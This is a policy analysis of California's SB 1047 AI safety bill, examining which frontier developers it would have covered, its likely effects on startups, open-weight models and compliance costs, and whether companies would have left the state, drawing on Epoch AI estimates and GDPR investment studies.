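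By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. It estimated that only two exceeded 10^26, though it had too little information to estimate several others. The table combines that list with Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4. It shows the five developers that had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

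| Developer | Largest training runs with an estimate, in operations | Kind of company |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Founded in 2023 with private investment, now part of SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Founded in 2021, backed by venture capital and large technology companies |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25; no figure for o3 | Founded in 2015, backed by venture capital and large technology companies |
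| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25; no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Part of a listed company |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Listed company |

Both Grok models would easily have exceeded the $100 million cost threshold too. Claude Opus 4 may or may not have met the computing threshold, since Epoch AI estimated that its training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations. Other counts differ slightly. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold along with a revenue test, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, wrote that it covered only three models at first, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

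The count for late 2026 is less certain because developers now publish so little about training. Grok 4 is still the largest run that Epoch AI has estimated, but it is very unlikely to be the largest anyone has carried out. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud took about 10^27 operations each, based on guesses about how many chips each company used and for how long. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of the most expensive known run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

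At least one developer has therefore crossed both thresholds, and Anthropic very probably has too. All five developers in the table have enough computing power to have done so. A few others, such as Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese company ByteDance, may also have trained a model that large. A reasonable guess is five to ten developers worldwide.

Whether any of these companies was a startup depends on the definition. None was a small company short of money and still looking for customers. But if a startup is any young private company funded by investors, Anthropic was one, and so was xAI when it released Grok-3 less than two years after its founding. Wiener's statement that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was therefore accurate if "startup" refers to a company's size, but not always if it refers to its age. Both Anthropic and xAI ended up supporting the bill, so neither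 fits the prediction of an exodus well.

### How many startups could have afforded a covered model

Venture funding gives a rough upper bound on how many startups could have trained a covered model, because a startup that spends more than $100 million on one training run usually raises the money through a megadeal. NVCA (2026) counted 487 megadeals in the United States in 2025, or 3.2 percent of 15,352 venture deals. NVCA opposed the bill, and AI companies raised far more in 2025 than they had when the legislature was debating it.

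Even 3.2 percent far overstates the share of startups covered, because it includes drug companies, defense manufacturers and software firms that train no large models. Most AI companies that raise $100 million also have uses for the money besides training. The remaining deals averaged $7.1 million. A startup that spent all of that on one training run, at the prices in the example above, would get about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the computing threshold.

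The bound isn't strict, because a company can save up several smaller rounds, pay for training out of revenue, or use free computing that the bill would have counted at the market price. Figures in NVCA's own letter of August 2024 suggest this would have been rare. The 4,200 Californian AI startups NVCA counted had raised $159 billion since 2020, an average of about $38 million each over more than four years. Most had probably raised much less, because a few very large companies pull the average up.

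The figures are even lower for the early-stage startups that a16z said routinely spent more than $100 million on training. In 2025, NVCA counted 5,049 seed and pre-seed deals, of which 14, or fewer than 3 in every 1,000, exceeded $100 million.

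## How startups below the threshold might still have been affected

Most AI startups would never have trained a covered model, but many would have built on one. Engine told Wiener that startups benefit when several developers compete to supply models. A law that burdened those developers could therefore have hurt startups it didn't regulate. a16z also argued that fine-tuning would bring startups under the law directly.

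### Fine-tuning another company's model

The July 3, 2024 version of the bill treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model, regardless of cost. Whoever fine-tuned it would have had the same duties as a company that had trained a covered model from scratch. Below that limit, the fine-tuned model would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have remained responsible for it.

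a16z pointed out in August that the definition of a derivative had no lower limit, and concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the duties applied to developers, and the July version defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or had fine-tuned one past the limit. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting a covered model would have made a derivative without becoming a developer. So a16z was wrong even about the version it was reading, though it was right that the $100 million test did not protect fine-tuners.

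In August, Wiener added a separate test for startups that fine-tuned existing models. Under the final text, fine-tuning produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour per chip, that much computing would have cost about $42 million in 2024, so the $10 million floor would have made no difference at first. It would have mattered once computing became much cheaper, or if the regulator had lowered the operations limit after 2027. If the regulator had lowered the limit to 10^24 operations, the July version would have covered a startup that spent about $1.4 million, while the final text would have exempted it unless the legislature passed a new law.

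The August amendments also addressed the problem that a startup downloading an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done on it. Calvin said a company would have had duties only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself.

None of this would have affected anyone until a covered model was available to fine-tune, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) noted that there was none in August 2024. The bill would still have placed one small duty directly on some startups, because contractors working for a covered developer could not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. A ten-person company that tested models for OpenAI, for example, would have had to obey that rule.

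### Whether developers would have withheld open-weight models

The more serious worry was that startups would have fewer good models to fine-tune. Lofgren argued that small companies had advanced models only because bigger companies released them, and that developers would stop releasing them if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organizations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but wanted it changed to avoid harming open-source developers.

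If Meta had spent $200 million training a model large enough to be covered, the final text would have required it to test whether the model or a modified copy could materially help someone cause a critical harm. If the tests found no serious danger, Meta could have published the weights. If they showed that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, Meta might still have offered it on its own servers, where it could filter requests and ban users. It could hardly have published the weights, because people can fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and Meta could not have recalled the copies.

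Meta would not have been liable for every misuse, although Lofgren's argument implied that it would. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, and a court would have considered how Meta's precautions compared with those of similar developers. The bill also excluded harm that Meta's release did not materially enable, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin wrote that Meta would not have been responsible for what a criminal did if the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model without Meta's help.

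But Meta would have had to make these judgments before releasing the model, and a court might have reviewed them after a disaster. A company that gives a model away has no revenue from selling it to weigh against even a small risk of enormous damages. Meta also could not have used its license to pass the liability on to startups that downloaded the model, because the bill made such contract terms void. That rule would have protected startups, but it would also have given Meta another reason not to release the weights.

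Wiener replied that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. a16z answered that contracts between developers and users usually limit such claims. Those contracts can limit claims by customers who signed them, but not by a stranger injured in an attack, so existing law already gave Meta some reason for caution. SB 1047 would have given it more by requiring tests in advance and letting the Attorney General sue.

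The August amendments also left an apparent drafting error in the final text, which counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap modifications that most startups make, although the bill's supporters assumed that the original developer would be responsible for them. Meta could not have relied on this gap, because the bill still required its tests to address the risk that people would modify the model or remove its safeguards.

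Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, accepted in *Guide to SB 1047* that it might keep some open-weight models off the market. He thought this would be right because it would happen only when a developer could not release the model with reasonable care. Even if he was correct, a startup that had planned to use such a model would have been unable to. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in its summary *Regulating the Future* (2024), also expected the bill to affect open-source models despite its narrow target.

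This risk therefore remained after the amendments, but it would have taken time to affect startups. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had not estimated any Meta model's training compute at 10^26 operations or more, so startups could have kept using Meta's released open-weight models. They would have been affected only if open-weight developers reached the threshold and then withheld a model they would otherwise have released.

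### Higher prices and sudden loss of access

Developers might have passed the cost of compliance on to their customers, including startups. The most obvious new expense was the yearly audit. Mowshowitz cited his own prediction market, which had very little trading and put the chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000 at 81 percent. That amount is 0.5 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest possible covered model. Testing, lawyers and record keeping would have cost more. If everything together came to $10 million a year, a developer with $1 billion in annual revenue could have recovered it by raising prices 1 percent, and few startups would close or move over such an increase.

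An earlier provision might have cost startups more. The July version of the bill required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform price lists. Cluster operators could still give discounts to universities, public bodies and noncommercial researchers, but the bill made no exception for startups. The requirement might have stopped suppliers from favoring their largest customers, but also ended special deals for startups. Wiener dropped the requirement in August after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences, according to Calvin.

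a16z also warned that startups might suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General ordered its developer to shut it down. The Attorney General could not have done this alone. Under the July version, a court could order a shutdown at the Attorney General's request, but only if the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

The August amendments deleted the references to shutdown and deletion orders, but also that restriction. Calvin argued that a court would still have needed evidence of a threatened irreparable injury, because California law already required this for injunctions. A court could therefore still have ordered a developer to stop offering a dangerous model, and a startup's product that relied on the developer's servers might have stopped working that day. The developer might also have shut the model down itself, under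 the conditions in its own safety protocol. Under the final text, developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but not whether it would disrupt ordinary business customers.

A startup running a downloaded copy would have been safer. Wiener had said in July that the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. a16z replied that the July definition applied this limit only to derivatives, not to covered models themselves. The ambiguity was real, and Wiener fixed it in August by adding the words "controlled by a developer".

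a16z's other objection was that every developer would need a shutdown mechanism, since nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. This was unconvincing for small companies. A startup that has budgeted $5 million for a training run knows in advance that it will not spend $100 million.

Startups that relied on a developer's servers could still have lost access to its model, but this would probably have been rare. Developers can also withdraw a model for their own reasons, so a careful startup would want a second supplier with or without the law.

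### The threat of perjury and the cost of unclear rules

The July version required a senior officer of each covered developer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. This clause led Y Combinator to warn in its June letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse.

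Wiener called this "categorically false". Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, he wrote, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. a16z conceded that he was generally right, but thought officers would still be afraid to swear to such uncertain forecasts. It expected lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates long and uninformative. It added that startups would have to pay outside lawyers for this advice, while large companies already had many in-house.

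Wiener was right about the law, and a16z had a reasonable point about how cautious executives behave, but neither point applied to startups below the threshold. a16z wrote that there was no exemption for startups. The bill did not exempt them by name, but only developers of covered models had to sign the certificate, which excluded companies that trained only small models.

Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, so the bill itself no longer created any criminal penalty. Calvin noted at the time that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply, so a deliberate lie could have had consequences.

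Complaints about the bill's vague wording had mixed success. Y Combinator thought the definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include Google's search algorithm. The definition was broad, but this mattered little because the bill regulated only models that also met the computing and cost thresholds. a16z objected that "reasonable assurance" of safety had no clear meaning. Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care", a standard courts already used in negligence cases, and listed factors for judging it. What counted as reasonable care for a new kind of AI model would still have been uncertain, but large developers would have borne most of the burden of resolving this.

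A small startup might have paid a lawyer to confirm that it was exempt, though the answer would usually have been simple. The law firm Morgan Lewis judged in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) that the bill was less likely to affect startups, at least in the near term. Startups might also have had to accept stricter terms of use from model developers. The bill would have barred developers from shifting their liability to customers, but not from monitoring customers more closely or forbidding risky uses.

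Unfounded fear could have done more damage than any of these costs. Mowshowitz cited an informal survey in which only about 25 percent of people were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered, although no agency had the power to lower it. This is weak evidence because he did not say who had answered, but it fits the public debate, in which prominent investors were telling founders that the bill covered them. Founders who believed this might have changed their plans needlessly, at least until it became clear that the state was leaving small companies alone.

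### Investors who looked ahead

The law could have lowered what investors would pay for a startup years away from the threshold, because some small companies might one day train covered models. If some companies had stopped developing models, as Engine feared, other startups would also have had fewer model suppliers to choose from.

The effect on startups' share prices was probably small. Suppose an investor expects a successful company to be worth $10 billion and to spend $10 million a year on compliance. If the investor values that expense at ten times its yearly cost, it reduces the company's value by $100 million, or 1 percent. The investor would then discount the startup's shares today by at most 1 percent, and by less if the company might succeed without ever training a covered model, as most would.

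The cost of liability for a catastrophe is harder to estimate, because the bill did not cap damages. Still, lawsuits under existing law could already have ruined a company whose negligence caused mass casualties. The more realistic concern was for the few startups that planned to train the largest models and had little money to spare. They might have delayed crossing the threshold or decided not to cross it. Startups that stayed below it would have gained a slight advantage, because the bill would have raised their biggest competitors' costs.

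### Effects on startups in Texas and in California

Most of the remaining costs would have depended on the model or the developer, regardless of where the startup was. The table compares two otherwise identical startups below the threshold.

| Possible effect | Startup in Texas | Startup in California |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withholds an open-weight model | Loses it | Loses it |
| A developer raises prices to pay for compliance | Pays more | Pays more |
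| A court stops a developer from offering a model | Loses access, unless the order applies only in California | Loses access |
| Investors expect future compliance costs | Worth slightly less if it will do business in California | Worth slightly less |
| Founders or investors wrongly think the law covers all AI companies in California | Might attract them | Might lose them |
| The state builds CalCompute | Probably can't use it | Might be able to use it |

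As Mowshowitz wrote, no model can be open in Texas and closed in California. A developer could have tried to exclude Californians through its license, much as Meta had kept a model out of Europe. That would have disadvantaged Californian startups, but the developer would have been responding to the rules about where the law applied as well as the derivative rules.

The mistaken belief that SB 1047 covered their startups could have pushed founders out of California, even though the bill gave them no reason to leave. The investors and trade groups that founders trusted were best placed to correct this belief, but several of them were spreading it.

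CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, might have given startups a reason to stay in California by providing them with cheap computing. Engine opposed the bill but praised this part, because computing is one of the main costs of developing AI. It preferred to pursue the idea through another bill, SB 893.

The final bill, however, provided only for a plan to create the cluster. The July version had required the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster itself. The August amendments replaced this with a 14-member group that would write a plan by January 1, 2026, and only if the legislature provided the money. NetChoice and its allies called the result "a mere feasibility study", which was fair. The bill set no size or budget for CalCompute and left the group to recommend who could use it. Wiener's office again presented the cluster as a benefit to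 startups in September 2025, when the legislature included it in SB 53.

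## Whether leaving California would have avoided the law

Companies that trained covered models would have borne most of SB 1047's direct costs, so they had the most to gain from leaving California if doing so would have exempted them. Y Combinator claimed in a June 2024 letter that companies outside the state would be "free from this burden as written". In July, Wiener called this false and wrote that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. a16z answered in August that the bill contained no such rule and that developers could avoid it by moving. Fortune reported that Wiener later dismissed the idea of companies fleeing as a "tired argument".

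### Whom the final text covered

a16z was right about the wording. In the California Legislature's final text, a developer was a person who trained a covered model, and a person was any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Neither definition mentioned California. The duties to write a safety protocol before training and to assess the model before releasing it had no geographical limit either. The closest thing to one was in the definition of critical infrastructure, which meant systems whose loss would do serious damage "in the state".

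The privacy law that Wiener cited, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, does have such a limit. It covers companies that do business in California and protects the state's residents. Wiener could have copied its wording into SB 1047. He rewrote several other passages that a16z had criticized in the same letter but did not change this one.

New York later wrote an explicit connection to the state into its RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest models. The law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part" in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which lists the phrase as an addition to what SB 53 contains. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the law as covering developers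 who make their models available in New York. A developer that moved from Manhattan to New Jersey but kept its New York customers would still be covered.

The literal text of SB 1047 would have covered a French company that trained a model in France and sold it only there, but nobody defended that reading. Wiener thought a court would narrow the law to developers with customers or operations in California, while a16z thought a court would limit it to developers working inside the state.

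### How far a state's law can reach

Courts presume that a state legislature means to regulate only conduct inside the state unless it clearly indicates otherwise. a16z cited a 2020 case, *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation*, in which a California court refused to apply the state's labor law to work a nonresident did elsewhere, even though the employee sometimes worked in California. SB 1047 included a clause requiring courts to interpret it liberally, but such a general instruction probably would not have overcome the presumption.

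The presumption would not have settled the matter, however, because a developer can act in more than one state. Suppose a company in Austin trains a covered model in Texas and sells access to it in Los Angeles. A court could apply the presumption to the training and still enforce the duties connected with release, because the company is offering the product in California. To defend itself after a disaster, the company would then have had to show that it took reasonable care, and a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, among other factors.

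a16z also argued that the bill violated the U.S. Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down even a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

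The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the cost of changing barns fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The pork producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. The producers also lost on the *Pike* test, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why, and the other four would have let that part of the case continue.

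a16z correctly told Wiener that a majority of the justices still accepted the balancing test. It did not mention that California had won. The decision suggests that a state may set conditions on products sold within its borders even when producers must meet those conditions somewhere else. It would have helped Wiener less than it might appear, though, because the pork law expressly regulated sales in California and SB 1047 did not. A court would first have had to decide that SB 1047 worked in the same way.

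a16z's two legal objections also led to different predictions. If the bill burdened trade throughout the country, it must have reached developers outside California, and moving would not have helped them. If it stopped at the border, moving would have helped, but the burden on other states would have been much smaller. Lawyers often make alternative arguments like these, and there is nothing wrong with that. But only the second supports the forecast that companies would relocate.

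Courts would probably have enforced at least the release duties against an out-of-state developer that offered a covered model to Californians. No court considered the bill, though, and the missing clause would have given such a developer a reasonable defense. SB 1047 also had a severability clause, so a court could have blocked it for training in other states and left it in force for training in California. That outcome would have given developers the strongest reason to move.

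Two steps short of relocating would have done little to avoid the law. OpenAI repeated Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere, but incorporation is a legal registration, and most venture-backed companies in California already register in Delaware. Neither Wiener's nor a16z's reading of the bill depended on where a company was incorporated. A San Francisco company might also have set up a Nevada subsidiary to do its training. But under the bill, if a company had arranged its affiliates to avoid liability unreasonably, and this would have frustrated enforcement, a court could have held all of them responsible.

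### What compliance would have cost

Encina Advisors predicted that companies would leave without estimating what compliance would cost them. The closest published figures concern similar rules elsewhere.

The most detailed cost estimate is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers a draft of the European Union's AI law. The draft would have required developers to test models, involve independent experts, document the results and run a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the group estimated about €644,000 for extra internal testing, €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, for a total of about €1.4 million (roughly $1.5 million).

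The Future Society put this cost at 0.07 percent of the investment in such a model. That percentage makes the cost look small because the €2 billion investment included buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse. The cost is about 1.5 percent of SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in rented computing. The group wanted stricter rules and described its figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations. It used San Francisco salaries and assumed five additional full-time staff, but it left out the testing that developers already did.

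Rinehart (2025), a critic of such laws, reported estimates of a similar size in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Several chatbots read an early version of the RAISE Act that included audits and a $100 million threshold. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $395 an hour, the highest market rate in an earlier article by Rinehart, 2,810 hours would cost only $1.1 million. Chatbots' guesses are poor evidence, but a critic of the law had no reason to prefer low ones.

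*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examined a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups replied that this was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, estimated that each company would spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Wan's company does not develop large AI models, and the rule required much less than SB 1047.

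None of these estimates includes the protection SB 1047 required against sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, which could easily have been the largest cost. For example, if testing, paperwork and the yearly audit cost $2 million, and a developer hired 20 more security specialists at $400,000 each, the total would be $10 million a year. Some of this spending would not have been new, because developers already have reasons to protect a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, as Wiener pointed out, the large laboratories had promised the White House to test their models.

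The table compares these illustrative costs with three training budgets and also shows the maximum penalties of 10 and 30 percent. The budgets include only computing costs, and the middle one is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Computing cost of the model | $2 million of compliance | $10 million of compliance | Maximum first penalty | Maximum later penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2% | 10% | $10 million | $30 million |
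| $490 million | 0.4% | 2% | $49 million | $147 million |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 1% | $100 million | $300 million |

Training costs have risen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $41 million to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so it would have been well under the threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the training programs behind 2026's leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Compliance costs would probably have risen too, but more slowly. The Future Society assumed that internal testing takes a third longer when the computing grows tenfold. Compliance would therefore have taken the largest share of the budget for a developer just over the threshold.

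The penalties are large compared with the cost of compliance, but they are a weak reason to move, since a developer that obeyed the law would never have owed them. Moving also would not have protected a developer from ordinary negligence claims by injured Californians.

### Why AI companies stay close together

Besides paying to move, a company that leaves the Bay Area loses some of the advantages of being near other AI firms. Economists have long given three reasons why firms in one industry gather in one place: they can hire from the same pool of specialists, work with nearby suppliers and investors, and pick up ideas from each other. An AI researcher in San Francisco can change employers without moving house, and a founder there can meet several investors in a day who have seen similar companies before.

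California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so employees can leave to join a rival or start one. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. An employer might prefer a state that enforces noncompetes because it could keep its own staff more easily, but it would find it harder to hire from other companies there.

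Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used American inventors' patents from 1971 to 2007 to measure how working near a technology cluster affects productivity. To separate the effect of a place from the talent of the people who choose to live there, Moretti looked at Rochester, New York, where digital photography ruined Kodak, the city's largest technology employer. Rochester's technology cluster shrank by about half after 1996. The productivity of inventors there who worked outside Kodak and photography fell by about 21 percent relative to inventors in other cities, although their own industries had not collapsed.

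Across the whole country the effect was smaller. Inventors in a cluster 10 percent larger produced about 0.7 percent more patents each, which implies that an inventor who moved to a cluster half the size would produce about 5 percent fewer. Patents are an imperfect measure of AI research, and the data end before video calls made it easier to work at a distance. A company that moved all its researchers together would also keep the benefit of having them near one another. The loss for an AI developer might be well above or below 5 percent.

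The figures Encina Advisors collected suggest that AI companies value being in the Bay Area. In 2023, the region accounted for more than half of the world's AI startup funding but only 16.6 percent of the deals. Founders could start small companies elsewhere, and most did. The companies that raised the largest sums, which were also the most likely to train covered models, were much more concentrated in the Bay Area. Encina Advisors cited this concentration to argue that California had the most to lose, but it is also a reason to expect that companies would accept some additional cost to stay.

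### When moving would have paid

Relocating makes financial sense if a company would save more in compliance each year than it would lose to moving costs and lower productivity. A company would gain from stopping sales in California if compliance costs more than the profit from its customers there. The table compares these amounts for three invented companies, using illustrative figures. For each company, moving costs $100,000 per employee, spread over five years. The average employee costs $400,000 a year and becomes 5 percent less productive outside the Bay Area. Californians provide 15 percent of each company's revenue, and half of that is profit.

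| | Small covered developer | Large covered developer | Uncovered startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 3,000 | 20 |
| Yearly revenue | $200 million | $10 billion | $2 million |
| Yearly compliance cost | $5 million | $20 million | None |
| Yearly cost of moving | $4 million | $60 million | $0.4 million |
| Yearly loss of productivity | $4 million | $60 million | $0.4 million |
| Result of moving if the law follows sales | Loses $8 million | Loses $120 million | Loses $0.8 million |
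| Result of moving if the law follows the place of training | Loses $3 million | Loses $100 million | Loses $0.8 million |
| Result of withdrawing if the law follows sales | Loses $10 million | Loses $730 million | Loses $0.15 million |

If the law applied to any company selling in California, moving out of the state would not have reduced compliance costs unless the company also stopped selling there. Wiener read the law more broadly, counting a company with offices in San Francisco as doing business in California even if it had no customers there. Under his reading, a company would have had to both withdraw its product from California and leave the state to avoid the law.

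If the law applies based on where a model is trained, then on these assumptions moving saves money when compliance costs more than $40,000 per employee each year. That is $8 million a year for the small developer, not far above the $5 million in the table, and $120 million for the large one. So if courts had taken a16z's view, a small, well-funded company training very large models might have had a good reason to leave, though there were few such companies.

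A new company has no moving costs. On the same assumptions, a new developer with 200 employees that started in Texas would save $5 million a year in compliance costs and lose $4 million in productivity, a net gain of $1 million. It was therefore more plausible that founders would start companies elsewhere than that existing companies would move, though again only if the founders meant to train covered models and the law did not apply to developers outside California.

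A startup that SB 1047 didn't cover would have had no compliance cost to escape under either rule. It might still have saved on rent, salaries and taxes by moving to Texas, but it could have done so without the law. Even a small compliance cost might have led a covered developer to leave if it was already close to doing so because of taxes.

"The place of training" is ambiguous because an engineer in San Francisco can start a training run on chips in Texas. If a court had decided that training happens where the chips are, a developer could have avoided the law by renting computing in another state, without moving its staff. California would have lost some data centers, which employ few people, but kept the company. The predicted exodus of engineers would have required a rule based on where people worked.

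### Products withheld from the European Union

Apple and Meta did withdraw products from Europe, as a16z had said, but neither company's withdrawal was permanent for every product. The rules involved also had little in common with SB 1047.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it might withhold Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and two screen-sharing features from the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones and iPads in the EU at the end of March 2025, about five months after its American release. Apple kept the screen-sharing feature that lets people control an iPhone from a Mac out of the EU for longer, and still blamed the Act in September 2025.

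Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which can interpret images as well as text, from the EU. It complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was over using people's Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. When it released the models that September, the license excluded people living in the EU and companies based mainly there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta imposed the same restriction on Llama 4 in April 2025.

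These cases weaken Wiener's argument that no developer would give up a market as large as California. The EU has more than ten times California's population, and Meta gave up part of that market for well over a year. But Meta gives its Llama models away, so it lost little direct revenue by excluding Europeans. A developer that charges for access would have lost much more.

Meta's license also shows how withdrawing a model from California might have given a startup that the law didn't cover a reason to move. The restriction depended on where a company had its main office, so a startup in Paris could have gained access by moving its headquarters to London. If Meta had written a similar license for California, a startup in Oakland that needed the newest Llama model might have considered moving to Nevada.

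Meta would have gained little from a license that excluded Californian users. Its headquarters are in Menlo Park, so on Wiener's reading it would still have been doing business in California. On a16z's reading, the law would have applied based on where a model was trained, so excluding Californian users would have made no difference. A developer with no offices or staff in California, such as Mistral in Paris, could have avoided the law by refusing Californian customers, but that would not have moved any jobs out of the state.

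## What studies of other laws and taxes show about investment and relocation

The strongest evidence for what investors predicted in 2024 comes from Europe, where venture deals fell relative to other places after the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. But the GDPR covered small startups directly, while SB 1047 would have exempted them. Studies of California give the prediction less support. They show that companies moving away account for very few of the jobs the state loses, although they can't count companies that started somewhere else instead.

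### Venture deals after the GDPR

The GDPR restricts how companies collect and use personal data, and its fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It applies to companies of every size, though small ones are excused from some record keeping.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding rounds in 24 EU countries with rounds in the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. It used the change in the United States to estimate what would have happened in Europe without GDPR, a method called difference-in-differences. By that measure, European startups closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week once enforcement began, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller.

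MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reported that total investment fell by $3.38 million a week for each country and industry group, against an average of $23.18 million. That is a drop of about 15 percent, not the half that those two figures together seem to imply, probably because a few enormous rounds dominate the total. Half of the European deals were for $1.42 million or less, while the average was about $22 million. A law can therefore hurt the typical startup badly with little effect on total investment.

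The same economists later extended the data to cover January 2014 to April 2019 and found a larger effect, 26.1 percent fewer deals a month. A 2021 press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, reports a decline of 34 percent for early-stage deals and 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old. The decline was greatest in the first six months. The published article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption and its enforcement.

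Comparing Europe with the United States can exaggerate Europe's loss. If each had 100 deals a month and investors moved 10 of Europe's to the United States, Europe would lose 10 percent of its deals, but the method would show a loss of 18 percent, because 90 is 18 percent less than 110. The economists also compared Europe with countries other than the United States, which reduces this problem, and got similar results.

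Jia, Jin and Wagman found that deals with investors from outside the EU fell the most, by 22.2 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for investors from another EU country and 12.1 percent for investors from the startup's own country. They suggested that local investors pulled back less because they knew more about how strictly the authorities would enforce the law and had fewer good alternatives.

A follow-up with more data supports part of this. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors led 20.6 percent fewer European deals after enforcement began. European investors led 13 percent fewer, but that drop was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), put the loss of American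 investment at about $1.6 billion a year and noted that the pullback eased over time.

In a revised version of the follow-up, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with industries that don't. This helps rule out the effects of events that hit all European startups, such as Brexit. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in the data-reliant industries, relative to the others. Some of the missing rounds may have gone ahead with a European partner, since joint deals became more common.

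These results are good evidence that a technology law can reduce venture investment within months. Data Catalyst, a technology policy institute, funded two of the authors, but the finding has held up under several research designs. However, most of those designs came from the same small group of economists and used the same two databases of deals.

The results apply only partly to SB 1047. The youngest companies, which the California bill would have exempted, suffered most under the GDPR. In Europe, nearby investors pulled back least, and Californian startups have many of their investors nearby, including a16z and Y Combinator. Jia and colleagues also warned that their results were difficult to generalize to other places.

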